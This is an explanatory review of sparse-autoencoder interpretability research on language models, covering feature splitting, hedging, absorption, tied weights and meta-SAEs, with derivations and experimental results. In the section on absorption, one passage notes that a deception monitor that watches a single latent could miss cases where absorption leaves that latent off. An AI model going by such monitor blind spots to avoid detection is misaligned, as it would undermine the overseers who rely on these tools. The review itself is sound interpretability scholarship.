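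| Inserting it into a smaller dictionary | Lowers the error | Counts the same content twice |

In the evidence from stitching, the 657 novel latents support the "true features" reading, and the latents with several matches support the composite reading. Training a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first can test the prediction about directions. Dorrell shows that under an L1 penalty, splitting can continue until every data point has its own latent, but no dictionary of practical size comes near that limit.

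A latent's effect on the next token is not enough to show that it is a separate feature. The latent for "the" in machine learning texts promotes "dataset", but a general latent for "the", which promotes nouns, and a latent for the topic, which would promote its vocabulary, might together have the same effect. Similarly, the base64 digit latent makes another digit less likely to come next, but a general latent for digits might do the same.

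Silent latents do not necessarily mean that a model has run out of concepts. In Templeton and colleagues' three dictionaries, the share of latents that never fired in a large sample rose from 2% to 35% and then 65% as dictionary size increased. Zhang and Wang's account would predict this rise if the model had run out of concepts, but the largest dictionary still lacked latents for about 40% of the London boroughs. Templeton and colleagues expect better training to reduce the number of silent latents.

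A fine latent may also be unimportant to the model. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Braun and colleagues in which an ordinary autoencoder used 593 latents for a single high-variance direction. Changing that direction did not affect the model's behaviour after the first token of a text. An autoencoder trained to preserve the model's output used two latents for it. Training to minimise reconstruction error favours fine distinctions wherever the activations vary a lot, whether or not later layers use them.

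### Continuous features and limits to growth

Some splitting fits neither reading, such as when a feature is continuous, like a position on a circle. Each latent has a fixed direction, so a dictionary has to cover the circle either with sums of a few directions or with many latents that each cover a small arc. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) found that autoencoders can slightly reduce their loss by "tiling" a circle with more latents that each fire less often.

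If only the nearest latent is active, eight evenly spaced directions leave about 5% of a circle's squared length unexplained, 16 leave 1.3% and 32 leave 0.3%. Each doubling cuts the error to about a quarter, but no number of latents brings it to zero. The narrow latents are pieces of a single feature, not conjunctions of broader latents or separate features of the model, and reading a function of position on the circle requires many of them.

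*The Geometric Wall* (2026) reports a related effect of curved data in real models, where the benefit of a larger dictionary varies from layer to layer and the geometry of the activations predicts this variation better than layer depth does. In a test on 150 synthetic curved surfaces, the number of dimensions determined how fast the error fell as the dictionary grew, and the curvature determined how much error remained at the largest size.

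For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Shi and colleagues cite a formula fitted to the share of variance that a dictionary of $m$ latents leaves unexplained:

$$0.186 + 2.708\,m^{-0.317}$$

The formula leaves 31% unrecovered with 16,384 latents and 22% with 1,048,576, so a dictionary 64 times as large recovers only nine percentage points more. The constant term suggests that nearly 19% would remain at any size, although Shi and colleagues caution that this is an extrapolation, not a proven limit. Most of the extra latents may be refining or recombining what the smaller dictionary already captured, but the formula can't distinguish between the two.

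Other recent comparisons have the same limitation. *Med-SegLens* (2026) tested autoencoders on a model that outlines structures in medical images, using dictionaries 8, 16 and 32 times as large as the activation vector. The smallest dictionary had broad, partly mixed latents, and the largest had more splitting and many more silent latents, so the researchers preferred the middle size. *C$^{2}$R* (2026) measures splitting by counting how many latents a classifier needs to recognise one concept, such as words that start with a given letter. This count measures breadth, and a high count could come from either refinement or composition, because both can spread a broad concept over many latents.

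In an appendix, Leask and colleagues removed up to 50 latents related to one concept and checked whether a classifier for that concept got worse while classifiers for other concepts did not. Larger dictionaries generally scored lower, though not at every step. Greater breadth may also explain this result, because if a concept is spread over several hundred latents, removing 50 leaves most of it in place.

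### Why a smaller dictionary doesn't return the parts

If a large dictionary has too many composites, training a smaller one may not recover the parts. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show that when an autoencoder has fewer latents than there are features, and the features are correlated, its latents mix parts of several features together. They call this feature hedging. Similar mixing occurs when L0 is too low, but hedging occurs when the dictionary has too few latents, and it is caused by the reconstruction error, not the sparsity penalty.

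Their simplest experiment has two perpendicular features and an autoencoder with a single latent. The first feature, $f_1$, is on for 25% of inputs. The second, $f_2$, is on for a fifth of those inputs and no others. The latent learns a direction whose $f_2$ component is about a quarter as large as its $f_1$ component, though ideally it would represent only $f_1$.

The reason is a compromise between two kinds of input. Leave out the bias and the sparsity penalty, and suppose the latent's direction is at an angle $\theta$ from $f_1$ towards $f_2$. If the latent reconstructs each input as well as one direction can, the average squared error is

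$$0.2\,\sin^2\theta + 0.05\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

The first term is the error on inputs with $f_1$ alone, which the tilt increases slightly, and the second is the error on inputs with both features, which the tilt reduces. The total error is 0.050 at $\theta = 0$ and reaches its minimum of 0.038 at about 13 degrees. At that angle the component of $f_2$ is 0.24 times that of $f_1$, close to what the trained autoencoder learned. A stronger sparsity penalty does not prevent the tilt, because $f_2$ never occurs without $f_1$, so the tilt doesn't make the latent fire on any more inputs.

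The mixing depends on how the two features are correlated. When they tended not to occur together, the latent acquired a negative component of $f_2$. When they tended to occur together but $f_2$ could also occur alone, a strong enough penalty prevented the mixing. When they were independent, the latent was correct, but the constant vector that the decoder adds to every reconstruction included some of $f_2$. Mutually exclusive features such as colours never occur together, so a dictionary too small for all of them might have a "red" latent with a negative component of blue.

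A hedged latent is not a conjunction, so it doesn't reduce the interaction order. The same is true of the mixed latents that form when L0 is too low. A smaller dictionary can therefore lack both an entry for the combination and a clean entry for one of its parts.

To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder, then continued training both it and a copy without the additions. If the old latents had been hedging, they should lose the components that the new latents represent. The researchers compared the old latents' decoder directions in the two autoencoders, measured how much of the difference lay along the new latents, and subtracted the result for 64 random directions. They used decoder directions because feature absorption mainly affects when a latent fires, while hedging also affects its direction.

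On Gemma-2-2b, with dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 latents, hedging fell as the dictionary grew but never reached zero. It was much stronger at 4,096 latents and below. In a separate test, a latent added to a dictionary of 8,192 learned to detect style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most in its direction was for the "rel" attribute, which web pages often use to link to style sheets.

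This means a small dictionary may not simply summarize a large one, since its broad latents may contain traces of features that have no latent of their own. A dictionary can also be too large and too small at once, because it may have latents for common combinations of features but lack latents for rare features. In Till's example, an autoencoder represents "A and B" instead of a rare feature C.

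Correlated features also cause problems in a larger test where the true features are known. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides artificial activations with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, many of them arranged in hierarchies, and recommends training dictionaries of 4,096 latents on them. The best autoencoder reached an average F1 score of about 0.88, where 1 means each latent fired exactly when its closest feature was present. Classifiers trained on the true labels reached 0.97 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the activations contained the information needed to identify those features more accurately. When the researchers made the features more strongly correlated, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations better but identified the features slightly worse.

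## Feature absorption as a trade of order for breadth

A dictionary can have a latent for a feature that fails to fire on some inputs where the feature is present. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a latent that fires on words starting with S but not on "short", where a latent for the word "short" fires instead. The paper calls this feature absorption. It affects features in a hierarchy, where one feature (the child) never occurs without another (the parent), as the word "short" always starts with S. The parent's latent stops firing on inputs with the child, and the child's latent adds both features' directions to the reconstruction.

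### A latent that skips "short"

The example comes from Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. In a dictionary of about 16,000 latents for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, latent 6510 appears to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. Latent 1085 fires on "short", "SHORT" and similar tokens. Latent 6510 does not fire on "short", although the model can spell the word and a linear probe for an initial S classifies it correctly.

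The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so the two add similar amounts of the "starts with S" direction. To check that the model uses this component, Chanin and colleagues removed latents one at a time while the model named the word's first letter. Removing latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. After they deleted the part of its direction that lies along the probe's direction, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect.

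Ordinary feature splitting leaves no such gap. In another Gemma Scope dictionary, one latent fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L". Someone looking for an initial L has to read both latents, but both are plainly about that letter, unlike a latent for the word "short", which someone looking for an initial S has no obvious reason to check.

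### Measuring absorption

Chanin and colleagues chose first letters because the right answer is known for every token. Their prompts give the model a few words with their first letters and then ask for the first letter of a new word. They tested all the Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents for the model's residual stream (the running vector that each layer reads and adds to), and trained smaller sets of autoencoders on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. For each letter, they measured absorption in four steps:

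1. Find the letter's main latents. There is usually one, but they include another if it raises a classifier's F1 score by more than 0.03, which allows for ordinary splitting.
2. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main latents fires.
3. For each of these tokens, estimate how much switching off each latent would lower the model's score for the right letter, compared with its average score for the other letters.
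4. Count the token as absorbed if the largest effect exceeds the second largest by at least 1.0, and the latent responsible has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly. Absorption occurred in every autoencoder tested, and the rate was higher in larger dictionaries and at lower L0. When the first-letter latents fired at low L0, the word usually started with their letter, but they missed many such words. Raising L0 made them miss fewer, but they also fired on many words that start with other letters.

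The measure is conservative because it ignores tokens where several latents share the parent's direction or where the main latent fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then attention heads have copied the letter to the position where the model answers, so switching off latents at the word changes little. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains that SAEBench, a standard suite of tests for sparse autoencoders, avoids this problem by measuring each latent's contribution along the probe's direction.

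Results from SAEBench agree with the original pattern. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) reports high absorption at low L0, and *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports that absorption increased with capacity in autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-3B. It is less clear how noisy the absorption score is. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found two of SAEBench's other measures unreliable, but did not audit the absorption score because it diagnoses one specific failure rather than measuring general quality.

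### Why absorption lowers the loss

Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption with four perpendicular features and four latents. One feature was on for 25% of inputs and the others for 5% each. When the features were independent, the autoencoder recovered all four exactly. When the second feature occurred only with the first, the first latent stopped firing on those inputs, and the second latent's direction became the sum of both features.

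They also proved that this lowers the loss. Let $p$ and $c$ be the directions of parent and child, perpendicular and of length 1, and let $\delta$ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. The parent's latent reads $p - \delta c$ from the activation vector and adds $p$ to the reconstruction. The child's latent reads $c$ and adds $c + \delta p$. On an input with both features, their activations are $1-\delta$ and 1, and the reconstruction is

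$$(1-\delta)\,p + (c + \delta p) = p + c$$

This reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$, and the sum of the activations falls from 2 to 1 as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1. If the decoder directions must have length 1, the sum is $(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which falls from 2 to about 1.41. L0 falls only at $\delta = 1$, when the parent's latent switches off.

The saving is the same as for Till's composite of two features, but Till's dictionary needed a third latent because either feature could occur alone. A child feature never occurs without its parent, so two latents cover every case, one for the parent alone and one for both together. Absorption can therefore happen in a dictionary with exactly as many latents as features.

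Absorption is often partial in practice. When the parent's strength varied slightly in one test, its latent still fired on inputs where both features had strength 1, but only at 0.22. Like Till's composites, the child's latent fits only one ratio of the two strengths, and the parent's latent makes up the difference. When the parent's strength fell to 0.75, its latent switched off. In another test, the parent was absent from 5% of the child's occurrences, and the parent's latent fired at 0.67 when both features were present. A BatchTopK autoencoder, which has no L1 penalty, also learned to absorb the parent, because using one fewer latent for the pair leaves one free to reconstruct something else.

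### Reading the parent from several latents

Let $P$ and $C$ be 1 when the parent and the child are on, and 0 otherwise. Under full absorption, the parent's latent becomes $P' = P - C$, so

$$P = P' + C$$

The parent still has order one, but its breadth has risen from one to two. With $m$ children that never occur together, $P = P' + C_1 + \dots + C_m$, so computing $P$ requires reading $m + 1$ latents.

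In return, absorption lowers L0. It doesn't lower the order, because $P$ and $C$ have only three possible joint states, and any function of those states already has order one in $P$ and $C$. The order falls earlier, when the dictionary gains a child latent for a conjunction. For example, if a dictionary with "blue" and "square" gains "blue square", a blue square activates all three latents. Since "blue square" is a child of both "blue" and "square", absorption turns those two into "blue but not square" and "square but not blue", which gives the one-hot code from Till's argument. In the trade of order for breadth, the extra latent therefore lowers the order, and absorption then lowers L0 and raises the breadth.

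If the children cover every case of the parent, $P'$ never fires. In the example of nine coloured shapes, every blue object is a circle, a square or a triangle, so full absorption leaves no objects on which the "blue" latent fires. Dorrell therefore describes absorption as feature splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "none of the others".

The algebra changes if two children can occur together. Then $P' = P(1 - C_1)(1 - C_2)$, and

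$$P = P' + C_1 + C_2 - C_1 C_2$$

Without the last term, an input with both children would count the parent twice. Absorption has raised the parent's order from one to two, and if up to $j$ children can occur at once, the order can reach $j$.

| Latents in the dictionary | Formula for the parent | Order | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent and children, no absorption | $P$ | 1 | 1 |
| One absorbing child | $P' + C$ | 1 | 2 |
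| $m$ exclusive children | $P' + C_1 + \dots + C_m$ | 1 | $m+1$ |
| Two overlapping children | $P' + C_1 + C_2 - C_1C_2$ | 2 | 3 |

The decoder has the same difficulty. Each child's latent adds the parent direction as well as its own, so when both fire the reconstruction is

$$(c_1 + p) + (c_2 + p) = c_1 + c_2 + 2p$$

which contains one $p$ too many. The parent's latent can't remove the surplus, because activations are never negative, and an ordinary decoder has no product term that could do it. Partial absorption is one way out. If each child's latent adds only $p/2$, and the parent's latent fires at 1/2 with one child and at 0 with two, every reconstruction is exact. The parent's strength is then a weighted sum of three activations, and none of the three shows it alone.

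### Absorbing latents that are not children

These formulas assume that the child implies the parent. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) checked this on the first-letter task, using 31 autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B that showed absorption. None of the 7,067 absorbing latents fired only on tokens that activate the parent's latent. This is partly due to absorption, since the parent's latent is off on the absorbed tokens. But about half of the tokens the absorbing latents fired on did not start with the letter, which is a stronger sign that these latents are not children.

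In one dictionary of about 4,000 latents, the main latent for S missed 682 test tokens. Absorption accounted for 486 of these misses, including 306 from a single latent that fires on the letters "st" anywhere in a token, as in "isStatic" and "RestController". Only 56% of the tokens it fires on start with S. If $C$ is "contains st", then $P' = P - PC$. Whenever $C$ is on, $P'$ is off whether or not the token starts with S, so the on/off states of these two latents are not enough to recover $P$. Adding the latents would produce false positives on tokens such as "RestController".

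The breadth can be large. In one of the study's dictionaries, with about 65,000 latents and an L0 of 40, each letter had about 79 absorbing latents, and 26 of them accounted for half of the absorbed tokens. If these were exclusive children, reading one letter would take about 80 latents, including the main one. Even those would miss some tokens, because in the TopK dictionaries of 16,000 and 65,000 latents with an L0 of at most 80, absorbing latents accounted for only 50% to 71% of the tokens that a letter's main latent missed. Some of the rest are words whose first letter the model encodes weakly. Of 84 Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber-" that the probe got right and the main latent missed, only one was absorbed.

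Breadth affects interventions as well as reading. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the first letter that Gemma-2-2B reported by switching off the latent for the true letter and switching on another letter's latent. Some words changed completely and others not at all, and the edits worked better with smaller dictionaries. Absorption would produce this pattern, since turning off the "starts with S" latent does nothing to a word on which it is already off. Anyone monitoring a model for deception by watching a single latent would likewise miss cases where absorption had left that latent off. Labelled examples reveal such misses in the first-letter task, but someone monitoring for deception may have no such labels.

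### Why an optimal dictionary cannot keep both

The proof by Chanin and colleagues follows one path from no absorption to full absorption. Dorrell asks more generally which dictionaries no small change can improve, under the L1 objective and without an encoder. For two latents $a$ and $d$, let $\mu_a$ be the average activation of $a$, and suppose $a$ is sometimes off. At an optimum, the cosine similarity between their decoder directions must satisfy

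$$\min_{z_d = 0} \frac{z_a - \mu_a}{\mu_a} \;\le\; -\cos\theta_{ad} \;\le\; \max_{z_d = 0} \frac{z_a - \mu_a}{\mu_a}$$

where the minimum and maximum are over the inputs on which $d$ is off. The fraction is the activation of $a$ on a scale where "off" is −1.

In the experiment with four features, the parent is on for 25% of inputs and the child for 5%. The child is off whenever the parent is off, so the fraction is always −1 if each has its own latent. The condition then requires the two latents to have a cosine similarity of 1, but perpendicular latents have a similarity of 0. A parent and a child can meet the condition only if their latents have the same direction, which effectively makes them one latent. Dorrell sums this up by saying that no optimal latent is active only when another is active.

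After absorption, the parent's latent is on for 20% of inputs and is never on at the same time as the child's. When the parent's latent is off, the fraction for the child ranges from −1 to 19. When the child's latent is off, the fraction for the parent ranges from −1 to 4. The cosine similarity of $p$ and $p + c$ is 0.71. Its negative, −0.71, lies within both ranges, so the absorbed pair passes.

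A related condition applies to features that the dictionary leaves out. If a dictionary has a latent for "dog" but none for "labrador", the optimal "dog" latent must include some of the labrador direction. Researchers observed this mixing in small dictionaries and called it feature hedging. A clean parent latent is therefore not optimal under this objective in either case. The optimal parent latent has a gap when the child has its own latent, and otherwise includes some of the child's direction.

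Dorrell tested the first condition on an autoencoder for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, using text from its training dataset, OpenWebText. Among 3,700 sufficiently active latents, no pair violated the condition, nor did any sampled set of up to 100. English Wikipedia also produced no violating pairs, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code did. Activations from other layers produced them too, and layers further from layer 8 produced more. On French text, a latent for French loan words fired so widely that it was on every time a latent for words like "as" was on. In code, a latent for stray spaces fired on indentation. It was on whenever a second latent, which responds to islands and beaches in ordinary text, fired inside nested blocks.

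The clean result on the training data is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the condition depends on the range of activations, and one input on which the child fires strongly without the parent can be enough to satisfy it. In the experiment where 5% of the child's occurrences were without the parent, separate latents for parent and child would satisfy the condition, yet the trained autoencoder still showed partial absorption. The failures on other data are more informative because they show that two latents can be nested on one kind of text and not on another. A list of latents that together recover a parent on web pages may therefore not recover it in French or in code.

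### Children that collapse into a parent

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" for a nearly opposite outcome, in which the children lose their latents and only a shared parent direction remains. For example, latents for apple, banana and pear might collapse into one for fruit. An appendix distinguishes this from the absorption that Chanin and colleagues measured, but the shared name makes the two easy to confuse.

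In their model, each child has the direction $v + \alpha r_i$. The parent direction $v$ is common to the family, $r_i$ is unique to the child, and $\alpha$ sets how much the children differ. All these directions are perpendicular and of length 1. The loss is the squared error plus $\lambda$ for every active latent. If $k$ children are on, a dictionary with a latent for each reconstructs the input exactly at a cost of $\lambda k$. A dictionary with only the parent uses one latent at strength $k$ and loses everything unique to the children, at a cost of $\lambda + \alpha^2 k$. The parent alone is at least as cheap when

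$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

If $\alpha^2 = 0.25$, the threshold is 0.5 for two active children and about 0.31 for five, and it approaches $\alpha^2$ as the number of active children $k$ grows. With only one active child, the parent alone is never the better choice.

The child latents in this model already contain the parent direction, just as absorbing latents do. The threshold is therefore the point above which collapsing the children is preferable to the absorption described by Chanin and colleagues. The collapse makes the dictionary smaller, and the parent can be read from one latent. But "apple" no longer has any order or breadth, because the latent's strength shows only how many children are on, not which ones. The model also avoids the problem of overlapping children by assumption, since an input with two children contains the parent direction twice.

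In 30 synthetic settings, the penalty at which the parent gave the lower loss on at least half of the inputs was within 15% of the prediction. This mainly checks the arithmetic, because it compares the same two losses as the formula and tests only the shortcut of using the most common number of active children. Trained TopK autoencoders, which are a better test, switched within one step of the predicted sparsity level in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, they kept a parent latent alongside latents for what was unique to the children.

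To test this on a real model, the researchers compared families of nouns from WordNet, a database of word meanings, with the decoder directions of a public autoencoder for Pythia-160m. Families with a lower predicted threshold should have latents closer to the family's shared direction than to its members' directions. After controlling for family size, the correlation between threshold and closeness was −0.68 at layer 6 and −0.93 at layer 11. On families set aside for a final test, it was −0.61 and −0.91. The correlation did not appear for random groups of nouns.

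This evidence has two weaknesses. First, the researchers developed the measure only after their preregistered test had failed. That test required a correlation of −0.6 or lower and found +0.41. Second, the predicted threshold for a real family uses the number of members instead of the number active at once. For families of four to ten members, $k/(k-1)$ varies only from 1.33 to 1.11, so the predictions depend mostly on how much the members differ. The correlation may partly reflect that similar words have similar directions, regardless of the sparsity penalty.

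### Tying the encoder to the decoder

Absorption, as Chanin and colleagues define it, requires the encoder and decoder to differ. The parent's latent reads $p - c$ but adds $p$, while the child's latent reads $c$ but adds $c + p$. One proposed fix is to tie the encoder and decoder, so that each latent reads the same direction it adds. A child's latent that added $c + p$ would then also respond to the parent alone.

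*Broken Latents*, a follow-up by members of the same team, reports that this works when there are at least as many latents as features. With eight latents for four independent features, an ordinary autoencoder learned a duplicate latent and a latent for a combination of two features. A tied autoencoder learned the four features and left the other four latents unused. It also correctly recovered a parent feature and two child features.

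When the team trained tied autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, however, they still found something like absorption. They found a possible cause in a synthetic test with 20 features and only five latents. Two of the features with latents were children of a feature without one. Each child's latent picked up part of the parent's direction and a negative component of the other child's direction, probably to offset the surplus parent direction when both children are on. Tying can't prevent this because it doesn't add latents for the features that lack them, and a language model probably has more features than any practical dictionary has latents.

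The mixed latents fired strongly on their own feature and weakly when only the parent was present, so the team added a penalty on weak activations. The penalty restored correct latents in the synthetic test. In a variant where the parent contributed most to the reconstruction error, the children's latents became clean but the parent lost its latent. The team could not get the method to work well on language models, and suspected that strong and weak activations overlap too much in those models to be separated.

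Some researchers still tie the weights. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) does so partly to prevent absorption, even though reconstruction may be worse. Other methods for reducing absorption change the dictionary's structure, for example by nesting smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace single decoder directions with small groups of directions that activate together. They measured less absorption than in standard autoencoders on GPT-2 and Mistral-7B, but reconstruction was less accurate in matched comparisons on GPT-2.

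## Autoencoders that decompose other autoencoders' latents

Leask and colleagues tested whether the finest latents of a large dictionary are composites by training a second sparse autoencoder to rebuild the first one's decoder directions from simpler ones. They call the second autoencoder a meta-SAE and its latents meta-latents. Bart, Michael and Patrick's earlier forum post on the same work, *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, includes more of the examples and a discussion of objections with readers.

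### From activations to decoder directions

The first autoencoder has 49,152 latents and reads layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, so each decoder direction is a list of 768 numbers. These 49,152 lists are the second autoencoder's entire training set, which contains no text. The second autoencoder has 2,304 meta-latents and approximates each direction $d_i$ as

$$d_i \approx b + \sum_k a_{ik}\,m_k$$

where $m_k$ is the direction of meta-latent $k$, $b$ is a constant vector, and on average only four of the activations $a_{ik}$ are non-zero. With 21 latents for every meta-latent, it can't simply copy the directions and has to find ones that many latents share. After training, the approximations explained 55.47% of the variance of the decoder directions.

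Putting this formula into the first autoencoder's decoder, and leaving out the constants, gives

$$\hat{x} \approx \sum_k \Big(\sum_i f_i(x)\,a_{ik}\Big)\,m_k$$

The strength of a meta-latent on a piece of text is therefore a weighted sum of ordinary latents, with no products between them, so it has order one. But each meta-latent is active on an average of 85 latents, so reading "German" from the large dictionary may require reading dozens of them. If a latent detects a combination, that detection happens in the first autoencoder's encoder, which is not an input to the meta-autoencoder.

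### Einstein and "talk"

The best-known example is a latent that fires on references to Albert Einstein. It activates six meta-latents:

| Meta-latent | Activation |
|---|---|
| Science and scientists | 0.31 |
| Prominent figures | 0.30 |
| Cosmic and astronomical terms | 0.25 |
| German names, places and words | 0.21 |
| Electricity and energy | 0.20 |
| Words starting with a capital E | 0.19 |

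The list is recognisably about Einstein, though Bart and colleagues note that the physics is mostly electricity and energy rather than relativity or quantum mechanics, which they suggest are rarer concepts. Other decompositions are more mixed. A latent for the Android operating system divides into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities, and the decomposition of one for rugby includes a meta-latent for words starting with R. The most frequently used meta-latent is active on 2% of all latents, or nearly a thousand, and has no clear meaning.

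Bart and colleagues also used the method to study feature splitting more closely, training one meta-autoencoder on the decoder directions of eight dictionaries of different sizes. In the dictionary of 24,576 latents, a latent for the word "talk" activated a single meta-latent, for talking and speaking. In the dictionary of 49,152, the latent split into seven narrower ones. These still activated the original meta-latent, and most also activated others, such as one for verbs used as nouns or one for verbs that open a sentence as a command. The narrower latents therefore look like the broad latent plus modifiers, although Bart and colleagues suspect that "talk" has its own meta-latent largely because directions close to it appear in several of the eight dictionaries and are therefore repeated in the training set.

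### Three checks on the decompositions

Leask and colleagues used a multiple-choice test to check whether the decompositions are meaningful beyond a few good examples. For each of 1,000 latents, they gave the language model GPT-4o-mini descriptions of that latent's active meta-latents and asked which of five latent descriptions fitted them best. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

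This is an easy test, because the four wrong answers were random latents. "Science" and "German" are enough to distinguish the Einstein latent from one for commas. A latent for Edison would be a harder alternative, since it is among the closest to Einstein's in the same dictionary (cosine similarity 0.47). GPT-4o-mini also wrote each meta-latent's description after seeing latents that activate it, and these may have included the one it later had to identify. The score is good evidence that meta-latents carry information about topic, but weaker evidence that they identify a latent's parts.

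Many meta-latents also closely match latents in a smaller dictionary, which has 3,072 latents and was trained on GPT-2's activations in the usual way. When the researchers replaced every meta-latent's direction with its nearest match from smaller dictionaries and retrained only the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. This result is the most useful one for the composite reading, because it connects the parts to latents that an autoencoder learns without being trained on the large dictionary. The two methods still group latents differently. Bart and colleagues linked latents of the large dictionary that shared a meta-latent, then drew an equal number of links between latents close to the same entry in the small dictionary, and only about 29% of the links were the same.

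The parts can also affect the model separately. Replacing GPT-2's "Tokyo" latent with its "Paris" latent changed the country, language, continent and currency that the model associated with Tokyo. After an edit to the meta-latents inside the Tokyo latent, the model preferred French and the euro but still placed Tokyo in Japan and Asia. However, the researchers found this edit by trying every combination of the two cities' meta-latents, and the meta-latents' labels don't explain well why it works. One of the meta-latents they removed was for references to Japan, yet the country stayed Japan. Adding a meta-latent for the letters "us" instead of the one for features of Romance languages made the model place Tokyo in France.

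### Ingredients without a firing rule

A latent's decoder direction doesn't determine when it fires, so decomposing that direction doesn't show that the Einstein latent is a conjunction of science, fame, Germany and the other ingredients in the table. A passage about Emmy Noether, a prominent German mathematician whose first name starts with E, has most of these ingredients, but an Einstein latent should not fire on it.

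Suppose a latent's direction is exactly the sum of the directions for "German" and "physicist". At least three firing rules are compatible with it, and they have different interaction orders in terms of the two parts:

| When the latent fires | Order in "German" and "physicist" |
|---|---|
| Whenever "German" is on, with or without "physicist" | 1 |
| Only when both are on | 2 |
| Only when the text mentions Einstein | None |

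The last latent has no interaction order because text about Max Planck also activates both parts, so no polynomial in those parts can distinguish Planck from Einstein. Only the middle case involves a trade-off between dictionary size and interaction order.

Bart and colleagues explain the Einstein latent by the last case. Einstein is always German and a scientist, so the sparsest solution is for his latent to include those directions too. The implication is one-way, since a German scientist need not be Einstein. Feature absorption works the same way, so a meta-autoencoder picks up both absorption and composition and can't distinguish them.

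Decomposing latents this way can also miss conjunctions. If the network's direction for Starbucks is not a sum of its directions for stars and coffee, a latent that fires exactly when both concepts are present will look indivisible.

A latent can closely match a feature's direction yet never fire when the feature is present. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained autoencoders on a small synthetic network that represented 22 known features well. In a poorly trained autoencoder, all 22 features had a latent with a closely matching direction, but 17 of those latents never fired when their feature was present. In a well-trained autoencoder, only two failed this way. The failures that remain after good training occur because Bal's measure ignores sign. If the network stores two features in opposite directions, one latent matches both but can fire for only one of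 them. A much smaller check on GPT-2 Small found one failure among seven matched concepts.

To test whether the Einstein latent is a conjunction, one would measure how often it fires on ordinary text when the smaller dictionary's latents for science, prominent figures and Germany are all on, and how often when at least one is off. A conjunction would fire nearly always in the first case and almost never in the second.

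### Forty bits and a remainder

The decomposition does show that the large dictionary is not a list of unrelated directions, and a little bookkeeping gives an idea of how much structure it has. The number of ways to choose four of 2,304 meta-latents is about $1.2 \times 10^{12}$, so naming the four takes

$$\log_2 \binom{2304}{4} \approx 40 \text{ bits}$$

Storing the meta-latents' activations at 8 bits each brings the total to 72 bits per latent. Storing the meta-latents' own directions adds another 288 bits per latent when divided among 49,152 latents. Each latent then takes 360 bits in all, compared with 6,144 bits for an unconstrained direction in GPT-2 Small, which is 768 numbers at the same precision.

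That comparison flatters the meta-autoencoder, because the 6,144 bits give the direction almost exactly and the 360 bits leave 45% of the variance unexplained. For a fairer one, suppose the directions were unrelated and spread evenly over all 768 dimensions. Information theory puts the least number of bits that would describe one of them equally roughly at

$$\frac{768}{2}\,\log_2\frac{1}{0.445} \approx 448$$

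By the same formula, 72 bits could explain at most about 12% of the variance of unrelated directions. Copying 2,304 of the 49,152 directions would add about 5 percentage points. The variance actually explained is 55%, so the latents must have much in common.

But most of the information about each latent is in the remainder. Subtracting the meta-latents' contribution saves roughly 448 of the 6,144 bits, and describing that contribution takes 360, so the net saving is about 88 bits, or between one and two per cent. Listing the meta-latents therefore barely shortens a description of the latent's exact direction. They are a good summary if the remainder doesn't matter, but nobody has established that it doesn't matter.

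Bart and colleagues write that the remainder may be something unique to Einstein or may itself be decomposable. It is probably large. If all the directions have length 1 and the six meta-latents are perpendicular, their activations account for only 37% of the squared length of the Einstein latent's direction.

Latents can share structure without being combinations of simpler features. If eleven latents for San Francisco all point in roughly the same direction, one meta-latent can represent what they share, even though none of them is such a combination. Some of the saving may also come from the latents using certain dimensions of the activation space more than others.

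One reader of the post doubted that the result revealed much about atomicity, since a small, somewhat lossy meta-autoencoder might work even on an ideal dictionary if discarding rare features added little error. The reply was that an ideal dictionary would have no structure relating its features, so a meta-autoencoder would have nothing to find, with the caveat that such a dictionary may be neither possible nor desirable. The 12% ceiling supports the first part of the reply, but the argument depends on what "ideal" means. Bricken and colleagues expected true features to cluster in similar directions, and a meta-autoencoder would compress those clusters too. So the 55% result is evidence that the latents are related, but not that they aren't real.

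The same reader said that one could equally describe large-dictionary latents as combinations of small-dictionary latents. Bart and colleagues agreed, and expect that fitting each direction as a sparse sum of a smaller dictionary's directions would give similar results. They regard the meta-autoencoder as one convenient method that takes less compute than training a small autoencoder from scratch.

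Another reader pointed out that common concepts appear often in an ordinary autoencoder's training data, while each latent appears only once in a meta-autoencoder's, however rarely it fires. The meta-autoencoder should therefore be coarser on common concepts and finer on rare ones. The reply called this plausible and added that training also rewards meta-autoencoders for learning features that split a lot, since those help to predict many latents. Because every latent counts equally, the 55% is a share of the dictionary, not of the model's activity on real text.

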